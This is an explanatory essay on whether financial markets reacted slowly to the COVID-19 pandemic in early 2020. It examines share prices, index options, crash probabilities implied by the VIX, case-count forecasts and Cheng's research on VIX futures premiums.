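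Forecasts of deaths show more clearly how much room for disagreement remained. On 26 January one amateur forecaster, after several hours of reading, put the chance of more than 50 million deaths within a year above 2%. The virus seemed to spread before symptoms appeared, few people were immune, and doctors had no treatment. Another participant in the same online discussion offered to bet $100 at even odds that confirmed deaths would not exceed 10,000 by the end of 2020. About a week later he put the chance of more than 10,000 at 60%, partly because the Metaculus median for deaths had risen from about 3,500 to just over 10,000.

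The users' median forecast was 10,000 deaths, but at one point they also saw about a 3% chance of more than 100 million. That chance alone adds at least 3 million deaths to the average forecast. Because stock prices depend on the average, an investor who looked only at the most likely outcome would have priced shares too high.

### Which shares fell first

Chinese investors had reacted strongly by then. China's exchanges closed for the Lunar New Year holiday after trading on 23 January, the day of the Wuhan lockdown. When they reopened on 3 February, nearly 3,000 shares fell by the maximum allowed in a day, according to *COVID-19 and financial market response in China* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021). *ESG Performance and Stock Price Volatility in Public Health Crisis* reports that the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, dropped from about 4,200 to 3,700. This 12% fall must include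 losses from before the holiday, because most Chinese shares could fall only 10% in a day.

In the United States, some companies' shares also did poorly while the S&P 500 rose. *Feverish Stock Price Reactions to COVID-19* (Ramelli and Wagner, 2020) studies companies in the Russell 3000, an index that covers about 98% of the value of the US stock market, and divides the episode into three phases. "Incubation" runs from 2 to 17 January, before China confirmed that the virus spread between people. "Outbreak" runs from 20 January to 21 February. "Fever" runs from 24 February, the first trading day after Italy put almost 50,000 people under lockdown, to 20 March.

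To separate a company's own fortunes from those of the whole market, Ramelli and Wagner calculated abnormal returns. Using daily prices from 2019, they estimated each share's beta, the percentage by which it tends to move when the market moves 1%. If a share has a beta of 1.5 and the market falls 2%, the share should fall 3%. If it falls 5% instead, its abnormal return is −2%. (The actual calculation first subtracts the interest rate on safe government debt, which makes almost no difference over a day.)

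The pandemic changed the betas, which is a problem for this method. Betas from the first quarter of 2020 had a correlation of only 0.17 with those from 2019, compared with about 0.51 between successive quarters of 2019. Ramelli and Wagner therefore repeated the analysis with unadjusted returns, and with a model that also allows for company size and share price relative to company assets. The results were similar overall.

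The study measured a company's dealings with China by counting how often its annual report mentioned the country in connection with imports or exports. About 42% of the companies had at least one such mention. From 2 January to 21 February, these companies' shares returned 2.27 percentage points less than those of comparable companies. During the Outbreak phase, the shares of a company with one standard deviation more mentions (about 13) returned 1.36 points less than those of otherwise similar companies in its industry. Companies that earned more of their revenue abroad also did worse.

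These differences are modest, but their timing suggests that investors were paying attention. Ship-tracking data show that Chinese exports fell sharply towards the end of January and partly resumed in early March. Share prices moved a few weeks ahead of both changes. When the outbreak eased in China and grew in Europe, companies with Chinese business stopped underperforming.

The differences between industries show that investors were pricing in an interruption of trade with China up to 21 February. There was little sign that they expected Americans to stop going out. Energy companies did badly from the start, while utilities, which sell mostly to American households and businesses, gained. Consumer services, which includes hotels and restaurants, did neither well nor badly until 21 February, then became one of the biggest losers. Shops selling food and other staples lagged in the first two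 phases and surged in the third.

Company managers and analysts had similar concerns. Ramelli and Wagner searched the transcripts of 2,736 conference calls, in which companies discuss their results and plans by telephone. No call before 20 January mentioned the virus, and United Airlines was the first to discuss it, on 22 January. During the Outbreak phase, analysts' questions about the virus went mainly to companies with international business, and the more international a company was, the more negative words its calls about the virus contained. Americans' Google searches for "coronavirus" reached a temporary peak at the end of January, then declined for some weeks.

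In the Fever phase, investors' concern shifted to whether companies could survive a loss of income at home. Stocks of companies with one standard deviation more debt returned about 3 percentage points less, and those of companies with little cash also had lower returns. The average stock in the sample fell 39% between 2 January and 20 March, with nearly all of the decline coming after 21 February.

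Abnormal returns exclude any movement that all shares have in common. Ramelli and Wagner's results therefore show that investors could tell more vulnerable companies from less vulnerable ones, but they do not show that the market as a whole was priced correctly.

### What index options showed

Options on the whole index fill part of this gap. By combining options with different fixed prices, a trader can bet on a narrow range of outcomes. Suppose she buys one call with a fixed price of 2,950 and one with 3,050, and sells two with 3,000. The package pays 50 points if the index ends at exactly 3,000, less if it ends nearby, and nothing below 2,950 or above 3,050. Analysts can infer the risk-neutral probability of an outcome near 3,000 from the package's cost. Repeating this for every level gives a complete risk-neutral distribution.

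*What do Index Options Teach us About Covid-19?* (Jackwerth, 2020) estimated such distributions for the S&P 500 from call prices, because its data on puts were faulty. For options expiring on 19 June, the distribution on 20 February looked much like the one on 2 January, but was further to the right, because the index had risen from 3,258 to 3,373, and somewhat narrower, because less time remained. Options expiring in December showed a similar pattern.

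He also split each distribution into a "normal" scenario and a "crash" scenario, whose centres were about 600 points apart on both dates. The crash scenario had a risk-neutral probability of about a third, but its centre was only about 10% below the index at the time, so it described an ordinary bad year. On 16 March, by contrast, options expiring in December implied a 42% chance of a crash scenario centred on 1,505, less than half the February record. According to trading records, financial firms bought crash protection during the four weeks before 16 March, while retail customers bought it in the following month, when prices were already recovering.

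Investors elsewhere reacted no sooner. *Covid-19 and market expectations* (Hanke, Kosolapova and Weissensteiner, 2020) applies the same approach to options on stock indices in the United States, Japan, Britain, Germany, France and Italy, and describes the first reaction in all six as "late, abrupt and simultaneous". It finds no sign until late February that option traders expected major economic effects. Differences between countries emerged only from mid-March, when traders became more pessimistic about Italy than about the others.

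Breugem, Corvino and colleagues (2024), in *Pandemic tail risk*, found an earlier warning in options on funds that each track one sector of the S&P 500. They ranked the sectors by how much of their work employees could do from home. Their main measure, the slope, shows how much more investors pay for protection against a very large fall than against a moderate one. The slope began to rise at the start of February for the sectors least suited to home working. For the index as a whole, it rose only from 0.157 to 0.167 before 19 February, then jumped to 0.54.

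If investors were already buying protection for companies whose staff could not work from home, some of them had foreseen the effects of social distancing. The statistical tests are weaker evidence of this than they appear. They show that protection for the sectors least suited to home working was more expensive, relative to protection for all other sectors, before 19 February than after. But this could happen without foresight if protection for the other sectors rose more in price once the crash had begun. The averages suggest something like this. The slope rose from 0.07 in the months before 20 January to 0.11 in the months after in the sectors least suited to home working, and from about 0.10 to 0.20 in the rest. The rise in early February is better evidence, although a test limited to the 30 days around the crash found no clear effect.

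### The chance of a crash implied by the VIX

The VIX's close of about 14 on 19 February puts a rough upper limit on the probability of a crash that option prices implied. Variance, the square of volatility, grows in proportion to time, so a yearly volatility of 14% corresponds to a variance over 30 days of:

0.14² / 12 ≈ 0.0016

Suppose that all of this variance came from a single possibility, a 30% fall in the index with risk-neutral probability p, and that the index would otherwise hardly move. The variance would then be about p × 0.30², or 0.09p. Setting this equal to 0.0016 gives:

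p ≈ 0.0016 / 0.09 ≈ 1.8%

A higher probability would have required a higher VIX. The exact VIX formula gives large falls more weight than an ordinary variance does, which lowers the limit on the probability to about 1.4%.

Investors almost certainly put the probability lower. Stocks move every month for reasons unrelated to crashes, and these movements account for most of the VIX. If they produced a yearly volatility of 10%, the remaining variance would allow a crash probability of only about 0.9%. If investors also valued a dollar after a crash twice as much as a dollar otherwise, their estimate of the probability was less than 0.5%.

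The S&P 500 closed 32% lower on 20 March than on 19 February, 30 days earlier. Traders could have bet on a crash cheaply, but the fall does not prove that the option prices were wrong, since events with a 1% chance sometimes happen.

The calculation is seriously limited by its short horizon. An investor who expected the virus to reach America in April and stocks to fall in May could still have thought a VIX of 14 was right. For options expiring on 19 June, Jackwerth estimated an annual volatility of about 15%, which allows a risk-neutral probability of up to 8% for a 30% fall over four months. This limit allows a higher probability of a pandemic, but the volatility estimated from these options had hardly changed since 2 January, when almost no investor had heard of the virus. Any added fear of a pandemic must therefore have been small, unless some other worry faded at the same time. Worry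 about the trade dispute between the United States and China, for example, may have eased after the two governments' agreement on 15 January.

The result also depends on the size of the fall. A VIX of 14 is consistent with a risk-neutral probability of up to 16% for a 10% fall, but it sets no limit on the probability of a pandemic that does not lower share prices.

### The record of earlier epidemics

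Investors had good reasons to expect little damage to share prices. Health authorities had stopped SARS within a year and had eventually contained the Ebola epidemic in West Africa. In *Lessons from covid predictions*, one forecaster recalls that in January 2020 he expected the new virus to level off before it went global, because swine flu, SARS, Ebola and Zika had all fizzled out. According to Jackwerth, the S&P 500 had not reacted to SARS or swine flu, but may have reacted slightly to Ebola.

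Four harmless scares are weak evidence that a fifth will be harmless, however. Laplace's rule of succession, a common way to estimate the chance of something that has not yet happened, adds one imaginary success and one failure to the record. After four scares and no disaster, it gives a one in six chance of disaster in the fifth. An investor would have needed a longer record or specific knowledge of the new virus to justify a much lower estimate, and much of what scientists had learned by February was worrying. The virus spread more easily than SARS, and some infected people seemed to pass it on before they felt ill.

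The news from China was more encouraging. The forecaster who warned of 50 million deaths had fitted an exponential curve to the early case counts. His curve reaches 44 million cases by 19 February, but China had confirmed only about 75,000. Testing missed many infections, but the lockdowns had clearly slowed the spread. A reasonable person could have taken this as a sign that governments could stop the virus, or that doing so required drastic measures.

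Even severe pandemics had had little visible effect on American share prices. Baker, Bloom and colleagues (2020), in *The Unprecedented Stock Market Reaction to COVID-19*, examined every day since 1900 on which the US market rose or fell by more than 2.5%. For each, they read the lead article on the market in the next day's newspapers and recorded the reporter's explanation. Reporters attributed none of the more than 1,100 such days before 24 February 2020 to an infectious disease.

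This record includes the flu of 1918 to 1920, which killed about 0.5% of the American population. Baker and colleagues note that the Dow Jones rose over most of 1918 and 1919. The flu pandemics of 1957–58 and 1968 killed about 116,000 and 100,000 Americans, and reporters did not blame them for any large market move either. Newspaper explanations could miss a slow decline caused by disease, and in 1918 the war obscured other influences on prices. Still, an investor who consulted this history in February 2020 would have found no pandemic that had cut share prices by a third.

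### The disease or the lockdowns

By 1 June 2020, COVID-19 had killed a smaller share of Americans than the pandemics of 1957–58 and 1968 had, yet the stock market had reacted far more strongly. Baker and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to government restrictions on business and to people's own decisions to stay at home. Both do more harm in a service economy, because many services bring customers and staff face to face. In 1918, 61% of American workers were in farming and manufacturing, compared with 10% a century later.

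If this explanation is right, the decisive error in February was about the response to the disease more than the disease itself. Suppose Fauci's near certainty meant a 90% chance of a pandemic, and that a pandemic would cut share values by 30% with widespread closures and by 1% without them. Two investors who agreed completely about the virus could still have valued the market differently. An investor who saw a 10% chance that a pandemic would bring closures should have marked the market down by 3.5%, and one who saw a 40% chance should have marked it down by 11%.

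Investors could have imagined lockdowns, since China had imposed one on Wuhan on 23 January and soon extended it to other cities. Apple had closed all its shops in mainland China by 1 February. But no Western country had yet tried a lockdown, and investors could have believed that only the Chinese government would.

Customers avoid hotels and restaurants in a bad epidemic even when the government lets them open, yet hotel and restaurant shares kept pace with the market until 21 February. Investors therefore seem to have given little weight to an American epidemic serious enough to change how people behaved, with or without official closures. It is unclear from share prices whether they expected the virus to stay mostly in Asia or to arrive and prove mild.

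## 20 February to early March 2020: selling begins as the virus spreads outside China

The S&P 500 fell on each of the seven trading days after its record close, losing 12.8% by 28 February. Most of the loss came in the last week of the month, when the index dropped 11.5% and its companies lost $3.2 trillion in value. *Coronavirus Effect Marks Historic Week for U.S. Equities* (Dhillon and Aurelio, 2020) ranks this as the third-largest weekly fall in 20 years. Between 19 and 29 February, the number of confirmed cases outside China rose from 924 to 6,009.

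### Case counts and daily price moves

The table compares the daily change in the index with the new cases that five countries reported to the WHO. The case figures are differences between the running totals in WordDisk's *COVID-19 pandemic cases in February 2020*, and the index changes come from closing levels listed by the data site StatMuse. The WHO closed each day's count in the morning, Geneva time, before trading began in New York. The row for 24 February covers the weekend.

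| Trading day | Italy | Iran | South Korea | Japan | United States | S&P 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 February | 0 | 2 | 53 | 12 | 0 | −0.4% |
| 21 February | 0 | 3 | 100 | 8 | 0 | −1.1% |
| 24 February | 121 | 38 | 559 | 51 | 20 | −3.4% |
| 25 February | 105 | 18 | 214 | 13 | 18 | −3.0% |
| 26 February | 93 | 34 | 284 | 7 | 0 | −0.4% |
| 27 February | 78 | 46 | 505 | 22 | 6 | −4.4% |
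| 28 February | 250 | 104 | 571 | 24 | 0 | −0.8% |

The American figures are a poor measure of spread within the country because most of the new cases were passengers whom the government had flown home from the Diamond Princess, a cruise ship quarantined in Japan.

South Korea's outbreak was clearly local, since the World Health Organization (2020) listed only 17 of the country's 763 cases by 24 February as infected abroad. Italy's total had risen from 3 to 124 over the weekend. While trading was still under way on Monday, Fortune (2020) attributed the selling to the spread outside China. The Los Angeles Times (2020) listed airlines and other travel companies among the hardest hit. More than two thirds of the day's fall had happened by the open, when the index was 2.4% below Friday's close, so anyone who decided to sell after reading the weekend's news was too late to get Friday's price.

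On 25 February the index opened slightly higher, then fell 3%. During trading hours that day, Nancy Messonnier, an official at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), told reporters to expect community spread in the United States. The fall looks like delayed selling, because Fauci had made a similar forecast in the New York Times on 2 February and the index had risen the next day. But Messonnier also spoke of closing schools and working from home, so her warning contained some news about how the authorities might respond, as well as about the disease.

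On 26 February the World Health Organization reported more new cases outside China (459) than inside it (412), and the S&P 500 barely moved. That evening the CDC announced the first American case with no known source. On 27 February the index lost 137.63 points, its largest one-day fall in points up to then.

On 28 February Italy and South Korea reported their largest increases in the table, yet the index closed only 0.8% lower. It had been down 4.1% earlier in the day but recovered most of that loss in the afternoon, when Jerome Powell, chair of the US Federal Reserve, said the central bank would "act as appropriate" to support the economy.

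Prices swung in the following week. CIDRAP's *COVID-19 cases surge in South Korea, Italy, and Iran* put the number of cases outside China at 7,160 on 1 March. By 6 March there were more than 17,000. The Federal Reserve cut its interest rate by half a percentage point on 3 March. The index ended the week 0.6% higher than it began. A trader who bet on a fall only because cases were multiplying would have made money in the last week of February and lost a little in the first week of March.

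Daily case counts are therefore a poor guide to daily price changes. *Association between COVID-19 cases and international equity indices* (2020) also found that the large market movements of March in 17 countries had little in common with the trend in new cases. Investors may still have been paying attention to the virus. If they expected 500 new cases and 500 appeared, they had no reason to value stocks differently.

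### Waiting for confirmed spread

*My stumble on COVID-19*, a post on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning, first describes the view that the market reacted late, then rejects it on the basis of a day-by-day list of confirmed cases by country. In this list, 21 February was the first day on which at least three countries besides China each had ten or more new cases. The United States had reported no more than two on any day since its first case a month earlier. The post concludes that investors had understood the early evidence and were waiting to see whether the virus would spread within other countries, and that they sold once it did and kept selling as more countries reported outbreaks.

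The WHO figures roughly support the date. South Korea, Iran and Japan all passed ten new cases in the report of 22 February, which mostly covers the day before, and Italy followed a day later. The writer chose his threshold after he knew when prices had fallen, but this is not a serious problem because similar thresholds give similar dates. A threshold of five cases leads to the same report, and requiring two countries instead of three moves the date only to 20 February.

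The argument is weaker where it claims that investors were right to wait, because a price should reflect some of the loss from a possible event before anyone has confirmed it. If investors in mid-February saw a one-in-five chance that the virus would soon spread in Europe, prices should already have reflected a fifth of the damage they expected from such a spread.

In the comments, a reader based this objection on option prices. Stocks might reasonably have stayed high until there was evidence of spread, but investors who considered spread a serious possibility should have bid up the price of protection against a fall before then. The reader said that the VIX, which is calculated from option prices, stayed low until about 20 February. The writer replied that it had risen from around 23 January, when more countries began to report cases, so investors had not ignored the risk, but he didn't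 know whether the rise was large enough.

His reply is correct about late January, but by 19 February the VIX had fallen back to about 14, which is consistent with at most about a 2% chance of a 30% crash within 30 days. Investors may have expected the damage to be small or to come later than that, but if they expected neither, the objection holds.

Another commenter thought investors had understood exponential growth but had given too much weight to Ebola, SARS and other outbreaks that health authorities had contained. Others pointed out that China's data were hard to interpret at the time. At least some professional investors had heard a clearer warning. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Financial Markets and News About the Coronavirus*, by Harry Mamaysky of Columbia Business School, cites a newspaper report that a medical expert from the Wellcome Trust, a health research foundation, told investors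 at a meeting on 31 January that the coming crisis would be surprisingly severe.

### How a correct price can keep falling

In the earlier example of an index worth 100 without a pandemic and 70 with one, the correct price is 97 when the probability of a pandemic is 10% and 85 when it is 50%.

A forecaster is calibrated if events she gives a 10% chance happen one time in ten, so a single outbreak cannot show whether stock prices were calibrated. For example, an index might stand at 97 during each of ten outbreaks. Nine die out and the index returns to 100 each time, for a total gain of 27 points. The other becomes a pandemic and the index falls 27 points, to 70. The price of 97 was right on average, but a historian who studied only the pandemic would conclude that investors had been far too optimistic.

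A calibrated forecast of 10% should climb to 50% in about one outbreak in five, and half of those outbreaks should then become pandemics. At 85, the index is as likely to return to 100 as to fall to 70, since it is halfway between the two. A trader who sells at 85 because the price has been falling should therefore break even over many outbreaks. If such traders regularly make money, or make money by selling after case counts that everyone has seen, the price was too high.

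Seven falls in a row are weak evidence of such a pattern. The count starts the day after a record high that is famous only because prices then fell, so the first fall was certain. If rises and falls were equally likely, the chance of six more falls would be one in 64, and the market has had many opportunities to produce such a streak.

The size of the fall is more informative because it shows how much investors must have learned. If they put the chance of a pandemic at 10% on 19 February, the 12.8% fall by 28 February implies that they had raised it to 51%. By Bayes' rule, that increase requires news about 9 times as likely to appear if a pandemic was coming as if it was not. If they had started at 1%, the same fall implies an increase to 43%, which requires news about 76 times as likely to appear if a pandemic was coming.

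Outbreaks on two continents within a few days could plausibly justify a factor of 9. A factor of 76 is harder to justify, since a country could have a large outbreak and still contain it, as South Korea did that spring. If the market began at 1%, investors were therefore probably also reacting late to older evidence. This conclusion depends on the assumed loss of 30% and on constant risk premiums. If investors also became more averse to risk, or expected greater damage from a pandemic than before, weaker evidence that one was coming would explain the same fall.

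### Infection forecasts and the next day's return

Alfaro, Chari and colleagues (2020), in *Aggregate and Firm-Level Stock Returns During Pandemics, in Real Time*, tried to measure the news in each day's case count by comparing it with what a simple model would have predicted. They used two standard curves for the total number of cases on day t:

exponential: cases = a × e^(rt)

logistic: cases = k / (1 + c × e^(−rt))

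In both curves, r is the growth rate. The exponential curve rises without limit, while the logistic curve levels off at k, the number of people who will eventually be infected. The constants a and c set the starting point.

Each day they refitted the curves to all the cases reported so far, keeping the best of 250 fits per curve from different starting guesses. The procedure could no longer fit a logistic curve to the United States data after 23 February, when the count jumped from 15 to 51 and showed no sign of levelling off, so they used the exponential curve.

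Suppose that on Monday evening the curve predicts 1,000 cases for Wednesday. Tuesday's count is higher than expected, and the new curve predicts 1,200. The revision is the difference between the natural logarithms of the two forecasts, or about 0.18. For each of 47 trading days between 22 January and 10 April, Alfaro and colleagues compared the revision in that day's forecast with that day's return on the Wilshire 5000, an index of nearly all American shares.

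Returns were lower when forecasts had risen. In the simplest version, using closing prices, the coefficient is −0.067, so the revision in the example goes with a fall of about 1.2%. The latest increase in reported cases added no significant explanatory power beyond the revision, as one would expect if investors had already priced in the growth they foresaw and reacted only to surprises.

Alfaro and colleagues applied the same method to the 2003 SARS outbreak in Hong Kong, where the logistic curve fitted better. They avoided mainland China because it published no daily counts until 26 March, when its first figure was 800 cases. They estimate that the market falls by 4 to 10% in the United States and 8 to 11% in Hong Kong when projected infections unexpectedly double.

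These percentages are somewhat too high for a doubling of the forecast, because they correspond to an increase of one in its natural logarithm, which multiplies the forecast by about 2.7. The coefficients imply that a doubling goes with a fall of about 3 to 7%.

The American estimate also has weaknesses as evidence about investors' reasoning. Revisions to projected cases account for only 7 to 10% of the variation in daily returns in the simpler versions. One of the most striking data points is 24 March, when projected cases fell by about 20% and the market rose more than 9%, but investors also heard that day of a $2 trillion government spending package. The study's control for such measures covers only 6 March and 25 to 27 March. The forecasts also use only American cases, so they leave out the news from Italy and South Korea in late February. The first large jump in the American count came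 mostly from the cruise ship.

### Did prices react a day late?

Alfaro and colleagues write that revisions forecast "next-day stock returns", but a footnote on timing suggests that traders could not have exploited this apparent delay. The count for Tuesday appeared after the market closed that day and before it opened on Wednesday, so traders could first react on Wednesday. To profit from the whole move, a trader would have had to sell on Tuesday afternoon, before the count existed.

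A real delay would show up in returns after Wednesday's opening. The study allows a rough check because it measures returns both from opening to opening and from close to close. If shares reacted fully to the overnight count at the opening, the two coefficients should be about equal. They are −0.040 for openings and −0.067 for closes, which suggests that only about 60% of the reaction had happened when trading began.

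The gap could easily be chance, since the second coefficient has a standard error of 0.030. It could also come from further news during the day, or from an index's official opening level, which uses old prices for shares that haven't traded yet. A better test would relate each revision to the return from that day's opening to its close. Without that test, the results fit an immediate reaction at least as well as a slow one.

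### Studies that find a slow response

Other economists have argued that the market was inefficient. The S&P 500 gained 1.97% with little volatility from 30 January, when the WHO declared an international emergency, to 21 February, then lost 11.49% in the following week. In *Efficient Markets Hypothesis in the Time of COVID-19*, Vasileiou (2021) thinks investors should have reacted to the declaration at once, because aircraft were making more than 160,000 flights a day, hundreds of thousands of people had already travelled from China to the United States, and over 80% of Americans lived in urban areas. He takes the low volatility as a sign that hardly anyone had considered a pandemic.

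The facts about travel are a good reason to expect the virus to spread, but the price comparison adds little to that evidence. Vasileiou argues that if a lower return and higher volatility in January would have been rational, the actual prices left out available information. But more than one price can be reasonable when the evidence is uncertain. The three-week average also hides an early reaction, since the index fell 1.8% the day after the declaration and then recovered. And he ends the calm period just before the crash, which nobody could have dated in advance.

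Vasileiou supports his argument with a runs test. A run is an unbroken series of rises or falls, so the seven falls after 19 February form part of a single run. If a market reacts slowly, each fall makes another fall more likely, and the data should contain fewer and longer runs than chance would produce. Between 2 January and 30 April he counted 56 runs, compared with 42.5 expected by chance. The difference is statistically significant, but it is the opposite of what his claim predicts, and such frequent changes of direction suggest overreaction or noise. The test also covers four months, so the large swings of March can hide a slow reaction in February.

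Vasileiou, Samitas and colleagues (2020), in *Health risk and the efficient market hypothesis in the time of COVID-19*, also conclude from simple statistics that markets sometimes reacted slowly to the news. Dias (2021), in *Do the Stock Market Indices Follow a Random Walk?*, rejected the hypothesis that prices moved randomly in six countries, including the United States, China and Italy, over a period ending in May 2020. He found "long memories", meaning that price changes have lasting effects on later ones. This result fits a slow reaction better than the runs test result does. However, one crash and one recovery dominate such a short period, and they can make prices look more predictable than they were to traders at the time. Dias also advises investors to avoid stock markets during the pandemic, but predictable prices would give traders more reason to take part.

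Two other studies found faster reactions. James and Menzies (2021), in *Efficiency of communities and financial markets during the 2020 pandemic*, compared share prices in 20 countries with Apple's data on people's movements, which they used as a rough measure of government restrictions. Their results suggest that investors responded to case data more efficiently than governments did. Many governments acted late, however, so this doesn't show that investors reacted quickly.

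Mamaysky analysed 72,263 Reuters articles about the virus from 17 January to the end of April. Stock prices, the VIX and bond markets were strongly correlated with case numbers two to four weeks later. This suggests foresight, but markets and case numbers each moved so far in one direction during March that they would have been correlated even if investors had foreseen little. His more informative daily results show that, until mid-March, bad news lowered prices on the day it appeared, and prices often recovered some or all of the loss the next day. Falling prices also led to gloomier articles the following day. Investors had paid little attention to warnings in early February, but by the end of the month they were apparently overreacting to individual reports.

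## Late February to April 2020: volatility futures priced below statistical forecasts

To show that a market reacted slowly, economists need an estimate of the right price, and nobody has a very good one for a stock index. Volatility is easier to forecast because it tends to return to its usual level after a shock. *Volatility Markets Underreacted to the Early Stages of the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Cheng, 2020) compared VIX futures prices with statistical forecasts of the VIX and provides the most direct evidence that a financial market under-reacted to the pandemic.

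### A bet on a number with a settlement date

Traders cannot buy or hold the VIX directly, as *VIX constant maturity futures trading strategy* points out, so they bet on it with futures. A trader who buys the March future at 26 gains 44 points if the VIX is 70 on the settlement date and loses 6 if it is 20.

The future resembles a prediction market contract, as Cheng notes, but its payoff depends on a number that is itself a market price. A trader who bought the March future was forecasting how much volatility option traders in mid-March would expect, and infections affected the payoff only by changing those traders' expectations.

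The price of a VIX future should normally be higher than the VIX that traders expect. The VIX jumps when stocks crash, so the future works as insurance for shareholders, who are willing to pay extra for it. Suppose the VIX is equally likely to end up at 40 after a crash or at 20 without one. The expected value is 30. If a dollar is worth twice as much to investors after a crash, the fair price of the future is (2 × 40 + 1 × 20)/3, or about 33. Cheng calls the difference the VIX premium:

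VIX premium = futures price − forecast of the VIX on the settlement date

The premium on the contract for the following month averaged 0.67 points from 2004 to March 2020, according to Cheng's April 2020 draft of the same paper. A negative premium is odd because it means insurance costs less than its expected payout.

### A forecast without hindsight

Cheng forecast the VIX with an autoregressive moving average (ARMA) model, a standard equation that predicts a series from its own past:

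Vₜ − m = a₁(Vₜ₋₁ − m) + a₂(Vₜ₋₂ − m) + eₜ + b₁eₜ₋₁ + b₂eₜ₋₂

Here Vₜ is the VIX on day t, m is its long-run average and eₜ is the day's surprise, the part the equation did not predict. The a₁ and a₂ terms pull the VIX back towards its average at the speed seen in the past, and the b₁ and b₂ terms allow the most recent surprises to fade at a different speed. For each trading day in 2020, Cheng estimated m and the coefficients from all VIX data between 1990 and the previous day, then ran the equation forward from that day's VIX to the settlement date, so a trader could have made the same forecast at the time.

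On 2 March the VIX closed at 33.4, and the March future had 12 trading days left. The model's forecast for the settlement date was 30.3. If the VIX's long-run average is about 20, the model expected roughly a quarter of the gap between the VIX and its average to close by then. The future's price was 26.3. Even if that price included no extra payment for insurance, it implied that more than half of the gap would close. Investors apparently expected the turmoil to fade much faster than past turmoil had.

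The table shows the VIX, the price of the contract that settled on 18 March and Cheng's forecast for that date.

| Date | VIX | March future | Forecast | Premium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 February | 14.4 | 15.4 | 15.2 | +0.2 |
| 21 February | 17.1 | 16.9 | 16.7 | +0.3 |
| 24 February | 25.0 | 20.1 | 21.1 | −1.0 |
| 28 February | 40.1 | 26.3 | 33.0 | −6.6 |
| 2 March | 33.4 | 26.3 | 30.3 | −4.0 |
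| 6 March | 41.9 | 35.8 | 37.5 | −1.7 |
| 12 March | 75.5 | 58.3 | 65.2 | −6.9 |
| 13 March | 57.8 | 53.4 | 55.8 | −2.3 |

On 12 March the VIX rose by 21 points, but the March future rose by only 12, although it had just four trading days left. It settled at 70. The forecasts were also too low, but they were closer to 70 than the futures prices were.

The April future was even cheaper relative to its forecast. On 28 February it cost 23 against a forecast of 31, which implied an expected gain of a little over 20% during March, but its price doubled to more than 46.

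The premium turned negative only on 24 February, when the crash had already begun. Cheng's forecast uses only the history of the VIX, so if option traders were ignoring the virus on 19 February, the forecast did not account for it either. His study can therefore test whether futures prices kept up with option prices once volatility had risen, but not whether option prices had reflected the medical evidence in the weeks before.

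The forecasts also became less accurate than the prices at some point in March. On 12 March the April future cost 46 and the forecast was 57. The contract settled on 15 April, and the VIX was about 40 the next day. The premium reached its lowest point, −11.7, on 26 March and was slightly positive by 16 April. Traders who bought futures in early April because the premium was still negative lost money, while investors who expected calm to return unusually quickly were right.

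### Did the premium predict returns before 2020?

Cheng considers a few months of data too short for firm statistical conclusions, so he tested the premium on the whole history of VIX futures, which began trading in 2004. If his forecasts are good, a future priced 10% below the forecast should gain about 10% on average by the time it settles. He converted each premium into a predicted monthly return and compared it with the actual return:

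actual return = a + b × predicted return

b should be about 1 if the premium measures real mispricing or a real reward for risk, and about 0 if it is only an error in the forecasting model. In the monthly data through 2019, b was 0.92 (standard error 0.30). In the daily data for 2020 alone, it was about 4, meaning that prices moved in the predicted direction by much more than predicted.

The pattern therefore doesn't depend on the pandemic. Cheng had also described it in *The VIX Premium* (2019), using data that ended in 2015. He could not have chosen his method to fit the events of 2020, so those events are a fair test of it.

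He also tested a rule under which a trader buys the following month's future when the premium is negative and sells it short when the premium is positive. She trades a day after seeing the signal, buying at dealers' ask price and selling at their lower bid price. She would have bought on 25 February 2020, after the S&P 500 had fallen 7.6% from its record. From 1 February to 27 March she would have earned more than 200%, before losing some of that gain in early April.

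Over the whole period since 2004, the rule earned 3.4% a month (3.5% in the April draft) after trading costs and after subtracting the return explained by its exposure to the stock market. The t-statistic is 2.2, just above the usual threshold of about 2 for statistical significance. A trader who always sold VIX futures short earned 0.8% a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

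However, much of the rule's profit comes from selling futures in calm periods, when the premium is positive and sellers are paid for providing insurance, which has little to do with under-reaction. In the draft's estimates for data ending in 2019, the rule earned 2.5% a month when it called for selling and only about 1% when it called for buying, and the estimate for buying is very imprecise. The buy signal still contained information, since a trader who stayed short in those periods lost about 2.9% a month, but trading costs seem to have absorbed much of the gain from buying. Before 2020, a fund would have had good reason to stop selling volatility when the premium turned negative, but less reason to start buying it.

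The closest precedent for 2020 is the financial crisis of 2008. On 10 October 2008 the VIX reached 70, but the November future settled at 38, about 20 points below Cheng's forecast. Cheng warns that the futures market was much smaller then and harder to trade in. The premium stayed positive during nearly all of the 2009 swine flu pandemic and became only slightly negative during the Ebola epidemic, when the VIX never exceeded 27. Cheng suggests that these mild episodes may have led investors to expect another mild one.

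Cheng also found that the premium was lowest when American case counts were growing fastest, with a correlation of −0.75 between the premium and the growth rate. This correlation is weaker evidence of a link than its size suggests, because each series went through one large swing that spring, and any two overlapping swings will be correlated. The correlation between changes in the two series was only −0.12.

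### A wrong forecast or a wrong price

A model based on past data could easily fail in an unprecedented event. The VIX had seldom been above 40 since 1990, so Cheng's estimate of how fast it falls from those levels depends on a handful of crises. If the VIX normally falls faster from 75 than from 25, the forecasts for March were too high, and the estimated premiums were negative only because of that error.

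Cheng tested whether his forecasts had been too high on past days with negative premiums and found no strong evidence that they had. When he lowered all the forecasts by a fixed amount, the trading rule's profits stayed the same or rose slightly. He also argues that random errors from a crude model would push b towards zero, making his result harder to obtain. These are good reasons to trust his result for the history as a whole. For March 2020, the best evidence that the forecast was not too high is that the future settled at 70, above both its price and the forecast, though one outcome cannot prove that either was biased.

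If the forecasts were about right, futures were too cheap, but investors were not necessarily too optimistic, because prices also depend on who is able to trade. A shortage of buyers could explain the low prices. Buying a future requires a cash deposit, called margin, and funds that were losing money on stocks may have had little cash to spare. Buyers also could not remove the risk by selling the VIX itself, so they had to be prepared for losses until the settlement date. Sellers who were nervous or short of cash cannot explain the low prices, because they would have sold less and prices would have risen.

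Cheng (2019) found that investors tend to want less protection from VIX futures when risk rises, which partly explains why the premium falls. In 2020, dealers, asset managers and hedge funds traded these futures in very different ways. Some investors might have bought futures as insurance in January and sold them in late February to collect their gains. If few others had the money to buy, the price would have been too low even if nobody had forecast the pandemic poorly.

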